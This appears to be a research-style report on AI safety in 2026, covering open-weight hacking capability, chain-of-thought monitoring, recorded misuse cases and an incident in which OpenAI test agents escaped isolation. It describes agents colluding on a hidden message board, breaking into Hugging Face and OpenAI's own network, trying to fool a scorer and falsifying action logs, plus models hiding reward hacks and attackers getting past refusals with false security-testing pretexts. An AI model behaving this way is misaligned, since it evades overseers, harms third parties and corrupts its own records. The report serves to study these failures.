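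The Chinese company Moonshot tried a similar approach with hacking in 2026. In a joint assessment that July, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies found that the safeguards on Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On a simulated company network with no active defenders, K3 completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten.

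The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which the public cannot do. GPT-5.5, for example, made no progress on any ExploitGym attack with OpenAI's filters on. An attacker without approved access may therefore get more help from a weaker open model than from a stronger closed one.

Moonshot announced K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 23, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by November 4. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had removed material related to cyberattacks from training, to avoid extending what freely available models could do. Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws gave these results:

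| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. But they reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so the released model was still far better at hacking than K3. One likely reason is that exploiting a flaw depends heavily on general programming skill. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of coding agents, 65.7% to 58.2%, and a developer can hardly remove that skill from a model it sells for writing software.

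Moonshot's comparison is still useful because it includes the same model without the cuts. Most developers that filter their training data publish no such comparison, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filtering had any effect. DeepSeek's open model scored higher on the same test than the version Moonshot released, which limits how much one company's restraint can reduce the risk.

### The case for open weights

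In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, needed an open model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models. Its staff first tried commercial models, but they had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked. Willison quotes the company's explanation that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face then worked out what had happened using GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own systems.

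Willison considers this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Strict filters hinder defenders who obey the rules, but not attackers who use unrestricted models. Closed developers have responded with vetted access, and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme lets approved defenders do much of this work. But a company that has not enrolled before an attack may have no time to apply during one, and it still depends on a provider's judgement of what counts as defence.

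Open weights also let outsiders study safety. Kini and colleagues could compare models before and after reasoning training because both versions were public. Researchers can seldom do this with closed models, so they rely more on the developers' reports. This difference in access may partly explain why more failures have been published for open models.

The main argument against open release is that it is permanent. If someone finds a serious weakness in a closed model, its developer can add a filter or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model can publish a safer successor, but attackers can keep using the old version.

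Supporters of open release reply that holding back one model achieves little if a similar one soon becomes available. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* treats K3's results as a sign of how quickly open models are following closed ones. But even a few months' delay can help cybersecurity if defenders use the stronger closed models during that time to find and repair flaws. Defenders can also use the open model once it is released.

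This argument is weaker for biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. An open model that helped novices make a dangerous virus could therefore do lasting harm even if it helped many more people with medical research. Releasing a model with strong hacking abilities can be reasonable where defenders are ready to use it, but similar confidence in releasing a model with strong biology abilities would require much better evidence that it does not help people make weapons.

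## Whether a model's written reasoning can be used to oversee it

Refusals, filters and account checks are meant to stop users from misusing a model. They do little when a model goes beyond its instructions for a user who means no harm, as o1-preview did when the system it was asked to hack failed to start. Catching that requires monitoring the model itself, and reasoning models provide more to monitor because they write down much of their reasoning.

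A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computing for each piece of text it produces. If a problem needs more steps in a row than that allows, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, much as a person needs paper for a long multiplication. So on a hard task, some of the model's thinking passes through text that people or other models can read. Before o1, OpenAI could look only at a model's activations, which are large blocks of numbers, and researchers had extracted just simple concepts from them.

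A model's written reasoning can also help to distinguish a mistake from a deliberate act. If a model does badly on a safety test, its reasoning might show whether it failed or held back, even if its actions don't. "Monitorability" here means how well someone reading a model's chain of thought can tell what the model is doing and why. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to include evidence from actions and outputs as well.

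### What the first monitor found

In 2024, OpenAI had GPT-4o read o1-preview's reasoning and answers to look for deception, meaning that o1-preview knowingly gave false information or left out something crucial. GPT-4o flagged 811 of 102,443 responses to artificial prompts, or 0.79%.

| Reason for the flag | Responses | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up information, with signs in the reasoning that the model knew | 389 | 0.38% |
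| Made-up information without such signs | 183 | 0.18% |
| Confident answer despite doubts in the reasoning | 18 | 0.02% |
| Other, mostly harmless | 221 | 0.22% |

The 0.38% of cases come closest to lying. In one of them, a user who had been discussing brownie recipes asked for more references. The model wrote in its reasoning that it could not look up web addresses and should write plausible ones, then listed a dozen references that did not exist. Someone who read only the answer would have seen an ordinary list. OpenAI found no case in which o1-preview deceived a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request.

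OpenAI had checked the monitor, GPT-4o, on a small set of deceptive and honest responses, where it was right 92% of the time. On the larger set, its false alarm rate must have been much lower than 8%, because at that rate it would have wrongly flagged more than 8,000 honest responses, far more than it did. The published figures do not show how many deceptive responses it missed.

In December 2024, OpenAI reported lower figures for the full o1. It said 0.17% of responses were flagged, including 0.04% that contained information the model knowingly made up. But it attributed the responses to o1 in one sentence and to o1-preview in another, so the drop is weak evidence that the newer model was more honest.

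### When the reasoning is worth reading

A monitor learns little from a model's chain of thought if the model can do the task without one. Monitoring also requires that the text be readable and that training has not taught the model to make it look good.

The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a study in which OpenAI warned against penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty by leaving its intentions out of the text while still misbehaving, so the developer loses the warning without fixing the problem. DeepSeek put milder pressure on how R1's reasoning looked by rewarding it for keeping to one language, which made the text easier to follow.

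OpenAI has a policy of not grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it found that it had accidentally done so for several models, including some in the GPT-5.4 family. It saw no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes one such possible effect. If a model mentioned a harmful goal in one chain of thought in a thousand, and training taught it to stop mentioning that goal, its overall monitorability score would hardly change, but overseers would lose the most important warning. Redwood said the public evidence could not exclude this possibility, and OpenAI staff thought it unlikely.

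Even without such pressure, models often fail to mention what influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's formatting data. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

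Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where a planted hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Such reward hacking is one of the behaviors developers most want a monitor to catch.

These results show that a lack of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning is poor evidence that the model is behaving well. They are weaker evidence against monitoring on hard tasks, because a model can copy a hinted answer without reasoning in writing. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested harder cases the same year and found that models struggle to evade monitors when they need written reasoning to do the task (*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*). Together, the two studies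 suggest that monitoring works best against misbehaviour that takes a lot of thinking.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and other organisations called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. They acknowledged that monitors would miss some misbehaviour and recommended using them alongside other methods. They also asked developers to consider how their choices in building a model would affect monitorability. For example, more reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from ordinary language, and new designs could let models reason without writing. Backing from rival companies gave the request weight, but developers were not required to follow it.

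At the end of 2025, reading a model's written reasoning still looked like a strong way to oversee it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concluded that this could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Baker and colleagues found that it also helped to ask the model follow-up questions and give the monitor the reasoning behind the model's replies.

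### How much models can do without writing

By December 2026, models had considerably less need to write out their working. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's tests of models before release and reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than AISI expected. AISI's *Loss of Oversight*, a May report that drew on interviews with 25 experts, had predicted a decline.

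In one of AISI's tests, a model must solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, since the models answer much faster.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar conclusion using a wider range of tasks. It estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before the model fails half the time. Without written reasoning, Astra's limit is probably 15 to 40 minutes, although it did so well on the tasks that anything from eight minutes to an hour is possible. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes around the end of the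 decade.

Newer models also have more control over what they write in their reasoning. When AISI asked models to leave out particular content, recent ones did better than older ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. In March 2026, OpenAI judged that such control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that time. Six months later, OpenAI's score for this ability had risen from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra, according to the news site Forkast. The score measures how well a model follows instructions about its reasoning, not how often it would hide something unprompted.

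OpenAI acknowledged a substantial fall in monitorability when it released Astra, and Google DeepMind acknowledged what sounds like a smaller fall for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI still considered Astra safer to release than its predecessor because it broke fewer rules in tests. Astra can be both safer and harder to monitor, but the evidence that it is safer depends partly on monitors that the fall in monitorability makes less reliable.

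### Why the written reasoning is shrinking

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study published by OpenAI researchers in November, traced some of the causes. It measured what models could do without writing and how well they controlled their reasoning. Models with better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, could do more without written steps. The researchers measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct next piece of text a higher probability. For example, perplexity is 4 if that probability is always one in four, and 2 if it is always one in two.

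Better prediction also makes models more useful in general, so a developer cannot easily give it up to preserve monitorability. Wang, Low and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. They caution that their two measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability.

The study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Some changes to a model's design also improve unwritten reasoning, which is relevant to a dispute about Astra. Astra uses a design called recurrent depth, which lets a model run its text through the same internal layers several times before writing anything, and so do more reasoning steps without writing them down.

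Mills (2026) reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputed a claim that a new technique had made Astra's reasoning less transparent. OpenAI said that Astra wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional. In the system card, OpenAI was quite confident that design changes did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The design could still have increased what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, and the November study makes this plausible.

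*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, raises another possibility, that Astra learned about monitoring from training data describing how AI companies do it. The commentary argues that if greater ability were the only cause, reading the reasoning would probably stop working within a year unless developers found a way to improve it. It seems unlikely to fail that soon for every kind of task. AISI still considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, and OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide a second meaning in ordinary-looking text. A project that takes a person weeks still requires far more steps than any model has managed without showing them.

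Developers also have few good alternatives to reading a model's reasoning. Monitors can read its actions, but subtle sabotage may look like an honest error. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read activations, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Readable reasoning also helps only if someone checks it, and OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, including during tests and training, only after the Hugging Face break-in.

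### When models suspect a test

Reading models' reasoning has also shown that they sometimes suspect they are being tested, which can make safety tests less reliable. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reported. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or more carelessly if it believes the situation isn't real.

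A model can consider the possibility without concluding that it is true, so results from the affected 96% of runs may still be useful. Testers can no longer simply discard these runs, because only about 40 in a test of 1,000 would remain, and those might be unusual in other ways.

OpenAI could make this comparison for Astra because suspicion of being tested was rarer in OpenAI's simulation of real coding work. Astra's reasoning showed such suspicion in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. After excluding cases where either model showed it, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This supports OpenAI's view that Astra behaves better, but the exclusion only covers cases where a model wrote down its suspicion.

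In Apollo Research's tests for deception, Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 41.1% of runs, and in 50.6% when it used the most reasoning. Apollo had only three days to test Astra and concluded that its low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its character either way. If later models voice suspicion less often, testers will have to work out whether the models suspect tests less often or just write about their suspicions less often.

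### Whether to hide the reasoning from users

OpenAI explained in its 2024 launch post for o1 why it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. It said the reasoning could not be trained on company policy or user preferences if it was to be useful for monitoring, and it did not want to show the public such unpolished text. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

Developers worry that rivals will train their own models on the reasoning. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats this as one of the most urgent forms of unauthorised copying, and points out that a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safety measures. The concern is credible because such training can require very few examples. But the forum represents companies that would lose business to such copies, so hiding the reasoning also protects their profits.

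The programmer Simon Willison objected in 2024 that hiding the reasoning was a step backwards for developers, who need to see how a model handled their instructions. Customers of o1 also paid for reasoning text that they could not read. A summary is a poor substitute for the full reasoning when checking a model's honesty, because another processing step determines what is left out. OpenAI trained its summariser to avoid forbidden content and found that summaries added such content to otherwise acceptable responses in only 0.06% of cases. The test did not measure how often summaries left out signs of deception.

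The safety case for hiding a model's reasoning from the public is reasonable. If users disliked what they read, the company would have a reason to train the reasoning to look better, and some chains of thought contain dangerous details that the final answer leaves out. Neither argument justifies hiding the reasoning from vetted testers. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing but had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with that of the older GPT-5.5.

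## Recorded misuse of deployed models

Developers monitor their customers as well as their models. In early 2024, OpenAI began publishing reports on the misuse it finds, and Anthropic publishes similar ones. These reports describe real attempts to misuse the models outside of tests.

### How the record is made

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds suspicious activity through automated tools, its enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who it was. They ban the accounts, use the findings to improve safeguards and publish selected cases.

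Security firms and governments can examine the malware on a victim's computer, but they often cannot tell whether a model wrote it. The model's developer can read the attacker's instructions but may not know what happened on the victim's network. The evidence for a case of misuse is therefore much stronger when the developer's records agree with what investigators found on the victim's systems.

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 67.3% of the accounts used Anthropic's models for offensive tools such as malware, the most common use. That figure partly reflects what Anthropic's detectors look for, and it does not show how common attackers are among all users. The mix of misuse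 also differs between companies. The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mostly scams and covert influence operations.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

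The attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source hacking tools. Their software divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, which got them past its refusals until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

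Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and building an attack, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. But people chose the targets, built the system and decided what to steal. The estimate covers Claude's share of the labour and doesn't measure how much of the skill it supplied.

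Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

That November, Ars Technica reported that outside security researchers doubted attackers were getting so much more from the model than other users could. Some compared the model to older hacking toolkits, which also automate parts of an attack. Anthropic's report named no victims and included no technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, so other defenders could not check its account. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, since it argued in the same report that Claude's abilities were crucial for defence.

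### The strongest cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026 and includes technical traces for several cases. Four of the hacking operations show how far the methods of 2025 have spread:

| Attackers | Reach | Work done by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-linked espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Ran phishing and rebuilt malware after security products detected it |
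| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Many companies, including about 200 customers of one software provider | Did nearly all the work of extracting over 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours |
| Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha | About 50 organisations | Searched for unknown flaws in security products, even while its operators were away |
| Lone French-speaking activist | European political parties, media and think tanks | Helped develop an attack on an undocumented WordPress flaw, which worked on at least four websites |

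The Russian-linked group's system is a particular problem for defenders because its agents watched for detection and kept altering the malware until it went unnoticed. Normally, once a security product can detect a piece of malware, the attacker has to spend time building a replacement. Microsoft had already described the group's method of attacking people through hotel Wi-Fi in a July account, which gives the case some outside support.

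According to CyberScoop's summary, Anthropic concluded that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. The cases support this only in part. Two of the Changsha operators were studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company. The activist is a better example, having alone run a month-long campaign on stolen access keys and taken about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. But Anthropic did not establish what the activist could have done without Claude.

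A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. One copy wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group hid its purpose and spread the work over separate sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

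Anthropic also described five biology cases, all involving working scientists whom it did not accuse of intending harm. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on stronger models limited the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The filters did not block it, because the proposal focused on weakening a virus. Anthropic did not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat, but they show that filters have difficulty when the same research could lead to a treatment or a weapon.

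Some misuse needs little technical skill. A Chinese studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. These personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including when a user disclosed a serious illness, Claude's reasoning recognised the harm, but it stayed in character.

Rival developers have also used deployed models' reasoning to train their own models. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Alibaba added an instruction to its requests that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then trained on the text. Anthropic found in its research that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even from exchanges that hardly mention those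 subjects.

Apart from one copying case, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models, which are stronger than the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models involved in these cases. It credited their safeguards for the lack of malicious hacking. That is plausible, but the public cannot use the Mythos models, and Anthropic can only count the misuse it detects.

### More flaws found, few repaired

People other than attackers also use models to look for software flaws. More than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

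Newly recorded software flaws are usually old mistakes that someone has just noticed. If a defender notices one first, the discovery can prevent an attack. Many flaws are in little-used software or behind other defences that make them hard to reach. Attackers often don't need a flaw. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions, for example, began with stolen login details.

The danger may have grown even though the percentage of flaws exploited held steady, because many more flaws were recorded. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those from 2025. This rough estimate counts flaws rather than attacks, and attackers may use one flaw against thousands of victims and another only once.

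Anthropic's models are finding software flaws much faster than the flaws are being fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers VulnCheck's review of the public ledger where Anthropic lists these flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total were marked as fixed, although some of the reports were probably recent.

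Until a flaw is repaired, an attacker with a similar model may find it independently. Publishing a repair creates another risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack anyone who has not updated. Models make it harder for defenders to update in time, because attackers can use them to turn a known flaw into a working attack with little effort.

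### Terrorism and the Belfer study

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a mass-casualty terrorist attack carried out with AI help. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock et al., 2026), an October paper by researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It sets out two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

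In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Pazzanese (2026) interviewed study co-author Stephen Casper about the findings. Casper defined a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds taken from laws on advanced AI. He expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

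That prediction would be wrong if the attackers used a well-protected closed model. But after a disaster, people may assume that any safeguards that failed were poor, so the test is only fair if someone judges the safeguards beforehand. Investigators would also have to identify the model. A closed model's developer may have records of the conversations, while a downloaded model may leave evidence only on the attackers' computers.

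The first such attack may also be more conventional than the study assumes. A September 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense urged developers to take conventional threats about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point in May 2026, argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable tools and that many feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, similarly expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If these publications are right, the first major attack with AI help could be a bombing, which predictions about cyber, biological and chemical attacks would not cover.

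Some terrorist groups already use AI in their ordinary operations. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews with former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, who said it had started using AI years earlier. Juelich, who also co-wrote the Belfer study, says the group uses AI in combat as well as in daily work. It is hard to tell from former members' recollections how much difference AI made to a particular attack. When a group already kills many people, it may also be hard to say when an attack counts as "AI-enabled".

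Juelich also cites a November report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable plans for bombings and attacks on the electrical grid. The result is evidence of weak safeguards, but the investigators were not terrorists and did not carry out the plans.

### What the record misses

The published cases show that people misuse these models, sometimes with serious results, but they leave some misuse out. Developers cannot monitor people who run downloaded models on their own computers. Attackers who used stolen access keys looked like legitimate customers even to the developers of closed models. One platform for life scientists reached Claude through a service that kept no record of the content, and it sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also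 describes attackers who use different models for different parts of an operation, so each company may see only part of it.

Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic published its most notable and novel cases and said they were not typical. An increase in published cases could therefore reflect more misuse, better detection or a decision to publish more of them.

It is harder still to know what the attackers could have done without a model. Anthropic tries to judge this from the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it has no comparison group like those in the controlled trials. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that attackers were fitting AI into their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. In such cases the model may mainly save time. The Yemeni group already had expertise and hardware, and the ShinyHunters affiliates belonged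 to a criminal trade that predates these models. None of the cases shows how much the model's reasoning contributed, as opposed to its other abilities.

Attackers' efforts to get access to the models are indirect evidence that the models help them. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried, without success, more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released.

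## The Hugging Face incident and the release OpenAI cancelled

Most people in the recorded misuse cases used a model for their own purposes. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems even though nobody had told them to.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a hacking test, on several models with reduced safeguards. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed environment. Some agents got past the controls, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them pass. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" that should never have happened.

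### The signs OpenAI missed

The trouble began during training on May 12, when an agent left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents began leaving notes there too, and the service became an unofficial message board. The dates in this table come from OpenAI, except June 27, which comes from *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

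| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp what this meant |
| June 27 | A team checking an automatic security alert found evidence of the board | The activity continued |
| July 4–5 | Heavy use by agents put the shared service out of action | Opened a security investigation, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
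| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board | Did not notice |
| July 11 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the attack | Had not yet connected it with the tests |
| July 19–20 | An alert led staff to agents inside OpenAI's own network | Began stopping the tests and traced the attack to them |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible | |

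The staff who responded in July treated the outage as an ordinary security problem. They closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. They did not know that agents meant to be isolated had been working together for weeks, so they had no reason to keep the tests switched off.

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face told the police about the attack before it knew who was behind it. OpenAI found out eight days after the break-in, and only after some of its agents had attacked OpenAI itself and gained full control of a research cluster. By then the agents had taken a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data and obtained credentials for its internal messaging system.

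An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company closely monitored agents on its coding platform but tested models on a separate system that was not monitored by default. OpenAI already used software to read models' chains of thought in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

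That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because it refers to the monitoring OpenAI had in late August, by which time the company had tuned its monitors to catch this kind of behaviour for its review of the incident. But the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing, and one described the activity on the board as "clearly infrastructure hacking". Even a less well-tuned monitor would have had a good chance of catching some of it if one had been running.

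### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the new message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the 1,200 took part in the attack.

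Most agents never found the board, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on it during the attack quickly joined in. They often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the group. One agent stopped because of this concern, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused throughout, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

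Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI found that the agents driving the incident had used an extremely large amount of reasoning. The persistence that helps a model finish a hard task can also keep it looking for ways around a task it cannot do.

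Early reports described the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The agents had already found a way to produce the secret text that proves success, but they had read that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, and they were looking for a way to fool it. OpenAI's own version of the test had no such check, and the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

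Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their work. At least 20% of those studied expressed clear interest in this, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some entries showing a different command from the one the agent had run. Wherever the investigators saw agents reason about falsification, the agents aimed to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. The agents showed little interest in changing their chains of thought, so in this case the written reasoning may have been a more reliable record than the log of actions. A model that wanted to deceive human investigators would presumably have altered both.

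Training had probably encouraged some of this behaviour. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that attempts to find hidden files and probe the environment's limits had become more common as training went on. The training had rewarded some of these attempts. Unauthorised messages between agents had also increased, and OpenAI thinks this grew out of training other agents to work in teams. In response, the company is expanding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

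### How much the investigation could check

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyse it. Jackson and Ford report that they had no access to the research model behind 95% of the agents, and got a much fuller set of data only near the end. Greenblatt wrote that this data greatly changed their understanding of what the agents had been doing.

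OpenAI also decided what the investigation covered. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, which left out the first signs in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings or whether its planned fixes would work, and they did not see the company's report before it came out. Outsiders therefore have good evidence of how the agents behaved at the height of the attack, but they have to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of how its oversight failed.

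OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* still thought the terms were far too restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash.

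On July 25, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence and to release the details of the attack for others to study, according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published a technical report a month later.

### Two pauses and a cancelled model

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It then allowed work to restart case by case. On August 18, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

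Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the August pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any development over safety concerns. The Hugging Face attack was only part of the reason. OpenAI's existing rules also called for a pause because Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the attack.

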